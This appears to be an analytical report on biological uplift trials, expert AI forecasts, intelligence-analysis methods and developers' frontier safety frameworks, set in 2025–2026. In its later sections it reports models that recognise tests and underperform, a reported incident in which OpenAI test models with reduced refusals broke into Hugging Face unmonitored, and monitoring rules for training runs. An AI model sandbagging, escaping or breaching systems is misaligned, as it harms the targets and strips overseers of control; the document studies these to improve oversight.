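The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were in use by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A finding of little uplift can go out of date quickly. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with only the internet, while its own trials in 2025 found a large difference. Safeguards may explain part of that change, since the models in the 2023 experiment could refuse requests. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have reported results for models released in 2026.

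People may also learn to use existing models better. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. But more practice may not be enough, because the heaviest users in the laboratory did no better at growing cells than the others.

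Experts as well as novices might misuse a model. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the participants in Cambridge lacked, and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's trials suggest that models improve experts' written work, but there seems to be no published trial of whether models also improve their laboratory work.

Even a modest uplift could matter. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the number of attempts stays the same, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 40%. Easier access to help might also encourage more people to try. Whether the increase justifies delaying a model depends on how likely an attack was before, which uplift trials do not measure.

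Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology, but they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their case against restricting models therefore depends on defences such as screening orders for biological supplies, and they call the American government's record of investing in such defences underwhelming. Until those defences exist, holding back a dangerous model may be one of the few protections available.

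The dispute is more fundamental when the danger is an AI system acting outside human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from such a system a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, and they favour research to find out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such risks can be treated as a separate category and given low priority. The decision rule pL > C supports the AI Futures Project here, because p can include doubt about whether the danger is real. If there is a 10% chance that it is real, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if so, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a sound basis for choosing those numbers. Uplift trials cannot settle this, because they measure how much a model helps people, not what it does on its own.

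### What each side has established

The sceptics have shown that a high score on biology questions is poor evidence of what a novice can do in a laboratory, and that the models of mid-2025 probably did not give novices a very large advantage there. Their evidence does not establish that newer models add little, or that trained biologists gain nothing from them. There is good evidence that models improve written answers and suggestive evidence that they improve plans, but nobody has shown that these gains extend to experts' laboratory work. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and several hundred novices, plus a separate comparison among trained biologists, would test most of the remaining dispute about biological uplift.

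## Expert forecasts, and methods for improving judgement

A laboratory trial with several hundred novices would take months, and a developer has to plan its safeguards before the results arrive. Developers and governments therefore also ask specialists which abilities they expect models to gain, and when. Enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts with what happened.

### Capabilities that arrived early

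The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what was in 2025 the largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

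Most respondents did not expect a model to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey and about five years early. The respondents had estimated that this capability would make an epidemic five times as likely. A government that had timed its safeguards by their forecasts would not have been ready for it.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the leading models closed and hard to trick, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

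In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI results that followed.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
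| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

*Probability that each group gave in 2022 to what later happened.*

All four surprises probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated errors would be. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

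The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader noted under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62% could plausibly have done the same.

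A later result supports the same conclusion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert predicted that the best model's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

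AI's hacking ability also surprised people who follow the field closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters who answered a survey by the AI Digest. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for difficult mathematics and machine-learning problems. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from professional hacking competitions, they expected a top score of 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Epoch AI read the reasons some forecasters gave and found two likely mistakes. Some had not extended the existing trend in scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny.

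### Forecasts that ran too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction.

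The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution. But they published the individual predictions, and their headline figure, which averages over categories, is less flattering than the 75% they would have got by averaging over those predictions directly.

Forecasters also greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The median forecast was that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%. Virologists may forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners because they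 do it every day, but the survey included only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models will do on tests and overestimate how well people will do when using them, though not always. For example, the AI Digest's forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

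The two biological surveys are hard to reconcile. Experts in the first said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues ran theirs after o3 had done so, and their median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3%. They surveyed different people. They also used a broader definition of disaster, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. Either the second group thought the capability mattered less, or many of them did not know that a model had it.

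### What a survey cannot show

Forecasts depend on who responds. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Few other groups would give similar answers. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no relation to views about long-term risk, so choosing only the people with the best records doesn't solve this selection problem.

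A median forecast can also hide deep disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. The panel's median expert gave an 80% probability to artificial general intelligence before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it comes. But the experts were predicting whether most of the panel would later vote that it existed. The standard was also high, because the system had to beat nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. Someone who expects very dangerous hacking systems in 2028 could therefore still answer 2050.

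Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if organisations take no new precautions. They define catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Because this definition is so broad, an expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack and one thinking of a pandemic can both answer "20%". Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

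The panel also gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with reasonable precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would exceed 70%. The risks overlap a good deal, so the answers imply a lower figure. Still, people who estimate the parts of a danger one by one often produce a total that they would reject if asked about the whole.

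Finally, forecasting harm requires more than forecasting capability. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a model will soon be able to help a small group make a pathogen, that the chance of such a group trying in a given year is 2%, and that one attempt in ten would succeed. The yearly risk is then 0.18%. Certainty about the capability would raise it only to 0.2%. The estimates that matter most concern attackers and defences, which virologists and AI researchers know less about.

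### Numbers in place of words

When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, readers could not tell whether it meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. If the threshold for acting were 5%, a 60% chance would call for action and a 2% chance would not.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described the same difficulty in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed tying each phrase to a range, so that "probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

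In a simple version of the procedure, each analyst writes down a probability, the event that would settle the forecast, and a date, and only then describes the judgement in words. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact numbers help in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded 888,328 forecasts from geopolitical tournaments to the ranges that standard intelligence phrases represent. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the exact numbers contained information that the phrases would have lost. Most of the questions resolved within months, so the test can't show that numbers are as informative for rarer or more distant dangers.

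### Training, teams and averaging

Numerical forecasts also let an organisation measure how accurate its forecasters are. The usual measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a break-in an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it does not happen, the score is 1.28. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

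IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, used this measure to judge a tournament between five university groups from 2011 to 2015. The groups could use any method to predict events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. *Compromising improves forecasting* reports that about 1,600 people took part in the first two years, under various forms of training, teamwork and tracking.

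The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, had randomly assigned people to these conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that training and teamwork both improved accuracy. Training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Teams shared information and argued over their reasons. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year together in elite teams, which did better still, though part of that gain came from selecting good forecasters.

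A later analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes another technique that requires little effort, in which experts list past cases that resemble the present one and rate how similar each one is. It raised accuracy from 32% to 46% when experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts.

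Averaging forecasts takes even less effort. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share, and in 2022 nearly everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. A sensible routine is to start with the trend and require a stated reason for any departure from it, though AISI's own trends for hacking ability were also too low.

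### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A team that has just seen an odd test result needs to work out what it means, which forecasting tournaments don't cover. Intelligence agencies have a well-known procedure for interpreting evidence, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

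This scoring can rank a well-supported explanation below one with almost no support. An explanation that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, while an explanation with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested this procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day of training in it. All 50 then had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the procedure chose it (36%), compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

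The procedure has no step for base rates, in this case the sizes of the tribes. Only three of the analysts who used it took them into account, compared with 13 of the others. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the sizes would have picked the Acanda tribe, which is the least likely of the four because it makes up only 5% of the population. An AI team makes the same mistake if it considers how well a log entry fits the idea of a dangerous model but not how common dangerous models are.

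*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports further results from the same 50 people. Those who used the procedure were much better at telling which facts were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. The experiment was limited because the analysts had little experience, the task was artificial, and a group of 50 is small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Most of the analysts also counted supporting evidence, which the procedure doesn't call for, so the experiment tested the procedure as people use it rather than as Heuer wrote it. Even so, the results give agencies little reason to make the procedure compulsory.

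Adjusting and averaging the analysts' answers improved accuracy more than training did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% among analysts without the procedure and 177% among those with it. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's answers to add up correctly, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, and groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, which makes some of this improvement less impressive. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, whereas averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking.

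### Rival teams

Another remedy for a comfortable explanation is to have a second team argue for a different one from the same evidence. The best-known attempt went badly. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let groups of outsiders compete with the agency's analysts in assessing Soviet nuclear forces. The group examining Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It argued that the agency's analysts had underestimated the threat because they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

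That was a fair question, but several of Team B's conclusions were far too alarming. Anne Hessing Cahn recounts in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993) that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might already be in service unnoticed.

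The organisers picked team members who were known to take a darker view of the Soviet Union. Nobody set up a team to argue that the agency was too worried. The press learned of the exercise within months, and it was used in a political dispute about arms control.

A rival team at an AI company could make the same mistake with missing evidence. Because some models can recognise a test and underperform, a suspicious reviewer can treat every clean result as a sign of concealment, and then no result could prove the reviewer wrong. The suspicion may be justified, but it stays testable only if both teams are required to write down, before the next test, which result would change their minds. For example, a team that suspects a model is hiding an ability might agree to lower its estimate if further training on the task brings out no new skill.

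One case is not enough to conclude that rival teams do more harm than good, but there is also little evidence that they change many minds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with opposing views had months to persuade each other, yet they disagreed about the risk from AI almost as much at the end as at the start.

### Indicators agreed in advance

An indicator list pairs each observation that would suggest a danger is approaching with a decision. As with capability thresholds, the people writing the list have to agree on it before they see the next result.

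Useful indicators can be hard to write. The last step of Heuer's procedure is to list indicators, which are future signs that would support or undermine the conclusion. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the trained analysts did so, and 27 of their 68 indicators could have counted either for or against the conclusion.

The following list is an invented example for a developer that fears its next model could break into an ordinary company's network without human help.

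| What staff observe | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model gets halfway through a simulated attack on a small company's network in any run. | The head of testing moves from six-monthly to monthly tests, and engineers start building access controls. |
| With safeguards off, the model completes the whole attack at least once in 20 runs. | A second team repeats the test within five days. Until it reports, only the testers may use the model. |
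| The second team gets the same result, or the model exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software. | The head of safety holds the release and tells the software's maker about any flaw. The chief executive can lift the hold only by giving written reasons. |
| The model tries to reach a computer outside the test. | The engineer on duty stops the run and cuts the connection. Nobody restarts it until the security team knows the cause. |

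A good indicator is one that dangerous models often show and harmless ones rarely do. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would break in on one attempt in ten. A dangerous model would then succeed at least once in a test of 20 runs 88% of the time. If faults in the test give a harmless model a false success in 5% of such tests, a single success raises the chance of danger from 10% to 66%. Writing much better code would be a poor indicator, because if 95% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones do so, seeing it raises the chance only from 10% to 11%.

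The list also needs a rule for lowering the alert. The developer should lower it only if the second team shows that the first result was a mistake, or that new safeguards stop the attack. A minimum waiting time, like the one used at Pinatubo, is not enough here, because a model does not lose an ability when a month passes without new warning signs.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether such lists lead to earlier action, at AI companies or elsewhere. The case for them rests mainly on examples like Pinatubo. The lists also miss whatever nobody thought to include. A developer can reduce this weakness by letting any employee report an unlisted surprise directly to the head of safety, and by rewriting the list whenever a new model passes the tests it refers to.

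## Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies already publish something close to a list of indicators in their safety frameworks, and they usually also name the people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

### From a test result to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

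Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that is good at hacking. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best tools available. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation.

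If the panel rates the model High, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well each safeguard would prevent it. The panel then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

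In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 audit updated in 2026, Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the policies of OpenAI and 11 other developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind go through similar steps but differ in how much they put in writing.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
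|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical | Capability levels, each tied to a standard of safeguards | A single critical level for most dangers |
| Alert level | Test scores fixed in advance | Tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power | Early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
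| Who may object | The advisory panel, the board, and any employee who suspects a breach | Staff, who can report breaches anonymously; the board and a separate trust see the reports | Almost nothing specified |
| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Stronger safeguards, and a pause in training if they are not ready | A recommended level of security, and other safeguards that the company "may" use |

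*Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause.*

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who makes the final decision also runs the company and is responsible for its income, so a warning can pass through every step and still be overruled to meet a launch date. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory panel's members for one-year terms and can act without them, and the framework states that the panel cannot "filibuster". The panel makes it harder for a warning to go unnoticed or for one person to explain it away, but only the board can stop leadership from overriding the panel.

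### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to its safety framework. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and other reports called the change a rewrite.

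OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any large reinforcement-learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers Californian and European legal duties and leaves the older framework in force alongside it.

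OpenAI seems to have changed its practice faster than its rules. That is better than the reverse, but outsiders have to work out the current rules from blog posts, which OpenAI can replace without marking what changed. In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

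### An audit of 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: finding risks, judging their size, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

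Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best clause on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The totals are low partly because the auditors scored the frameworks against a demanding ideal, which they call aspirational and took from an earlier proposal by some of the same people. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The comparison between companies and the clauses quoted in support of each score are more informative than the totals. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which is no longer in force.

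Stelling and colleagues gave some of their lowest scores for whether a company has people whose job includes challenging management's decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, and the top scorers, including OpenAI, got 50%. Anthropic got 25% because it asks for feedback only when it chooses to and has no standing group to provide it. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and none of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

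Anthropic did far better, at 90%, on protecting staff who speak up. It promised a channel for anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, and discounted warnings often begin with a disagreement among colleagues over how to read a test result, which is not a breach.

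Readers can't tell from a company's documents whether it keeps its promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Its draft framework of February 2025 had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues could tell that Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds only because others had tested the model.

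Judging a company by its written framework can also underrate it, since a careful company may write little down. The presence of a clause doesn't show that it is any good, because a company can earn marks for a precise threshold that it has set too high to catch anything. A framework also doesn't show whether the company has the staff to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, and the text of its framework doesn't show which account is right.

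### Dangers missing from the list

A safety framework directs a developer's attention to the dangers it names. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The previous version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

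OpenAI now tracks a capability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that is new and either immediate or irreparable. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that much of the response has to come from society as a whole, but thought OpenAI should still keep monitoring the capability.

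It is reasonable to set thresholds only for dangers that tests can measure, because staff can't enforce a threshold they can't test. But this requirement also excludes poorly understood dangers. OpenAI keeps a second list for some of these, including models that hide their abilities in tests, undermine safeguards or copy themselves to survive. For most dangers on that list, it promises research and a possible response but sets no threshold that would stop a release.

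Neither list helps with a danger that nobody has thought of. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. In an early draft of its framework, OpenAI gave a team the job of finding new categories of risk and described its list as almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the current version.

### Vague thresholds

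OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the laboratory trial in Massachusetts, AI made a novice an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Readers of the framework could disagree about whether that is meaningful. The trial also compared AI with the internet of 2025, not the tools of 2021, so it didn't measure the improvement that OpenAI's threshold is based on.

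Some thresholds are more precise. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. But Google DeepMind has made some of its thresholds less precise. Version 2.0 of its framework described a dangerous speed-up of AI research as, for example, double the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company also merged two hacking thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one looser definition.

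Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep thresholds vague. A precise threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and models can reach near-maximum scores on a test within months. A company that has committed to a particular score may then have to choose between following a bad rule and breaking its commitment. But when a threshold is vague, the people under pressure to release the model decide what it means after they have seen the test result.

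Most companies are vaguer still about how much risk they accept. OpenAI defines severe harm but not how likely it would have to be. If a release had a one in 100 chance of killing 5,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 50; at one in 10,000, it would be 0.5. OpenAI's framework would allow either, because it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. None of the 12 companies stated an acceptable combination of probability and harm. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the second version as clearer than the first but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

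### Danger before release

Early frameworks focused on release because that is when criminals get access to a model. But a model that can act by itself may cause harm sooner, while its developer is still testing it.

The second version of OpenAI's framework addresses part of this problem by requiring protection against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model is rated High for hacking. This doesn't cover benchmark runs, which are neither large-scale internal use nor releases. Yet a model is most dangerous during these runs, because good elicitation means removing its refusals and giving it powerful tools. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the models that broke into Hugging Face that month were in an internal test of this kind, with their refusals reduced.

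OpenAI later admitted that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and its biggest training runs, and not every training run or test in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI investigators, which examine what the model did and what it wrote while reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20%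 as much computing power as running the monitored models.

This rule is sounder than most in the framework itself because it has a time limit and requires a pause, not a longer discussion, when there is doubt. It also costs little to apply, since restarting a run is far cheaper than delaying a product. The same rule is unlikely to work as smoothly a week before a launch.

### Loosening under competition

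All three leading frameworks in the table take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance in version 3.0 of its framework, and Anthropic already had one.

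OpenAI's last condition keeps it from becoming the least careful company, but still lets it weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards stopped 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its own rate drop to 55% and still be more protective. The only barrier would be the requirement that OpenAI itself judge that overall risk had not meaningfully risen. If several companies have such a clause, each one that weakens its safeguards lowers the standard for the others.

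Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The policy had begun as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

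Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. It said the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Instead of a pause, Anthropic promised regular reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI did not do when they loosened their own frameworks.

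Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* magazine he feared that danger would increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Other researchers had already warned that standards tied to competitors could weaken across the industry. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead also has to judge its own lead, and the frameworks constrain it least when its competitors are closest.

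Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals are close behind and less careful. But each leading developer can reason the same way about the others, and then none of them stops, even if all would prefer a general halt. The old promise never faced a serious test, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some training without a rule that forced them to, so a developer may still show restraint after dropping a pledge. However, outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to its promise.

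A shared rule would answer Anthropic's objection, and OpenAI has proposed one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested common limits on models' capabilities. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

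OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, so for now it offers no more protection against a race than the separate frameworks do.

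### Acting before the proof is in

The best evidence that frameworks change decisions comes from models that developers placed at a higher capability level before they had proof that the models belonged there. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it trained the system to refuse dangerous requests more often, ran automated monitors on its conversations and set up a process for banning users who misused it.

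OpenAI then extended the approach to hacking. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High risk for hacking, the first model it had launched at that level. It added monitoring and limited the most sensitive uses to vetted customers.

Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Its current policy calls the corresponding threshold CB-1, which covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached this threshold and uses filters to block dangerous requests.

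Developers need stronger evidence to say that a model has a dangerous capability than to say that they cannot rule it out. To show that the model has the capability, testers need to see it do the dangerous thing, or something very close to it. Developers may be unable to rule the capability out merely because their tests have become too easy for the model, or because a trial with novices would take months.

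The difference should affect how developers describe the danger more than whether they act on it. A small chance of danger can justify safeguards, and a framework that waits for someone to demonstrate the danger delays them.

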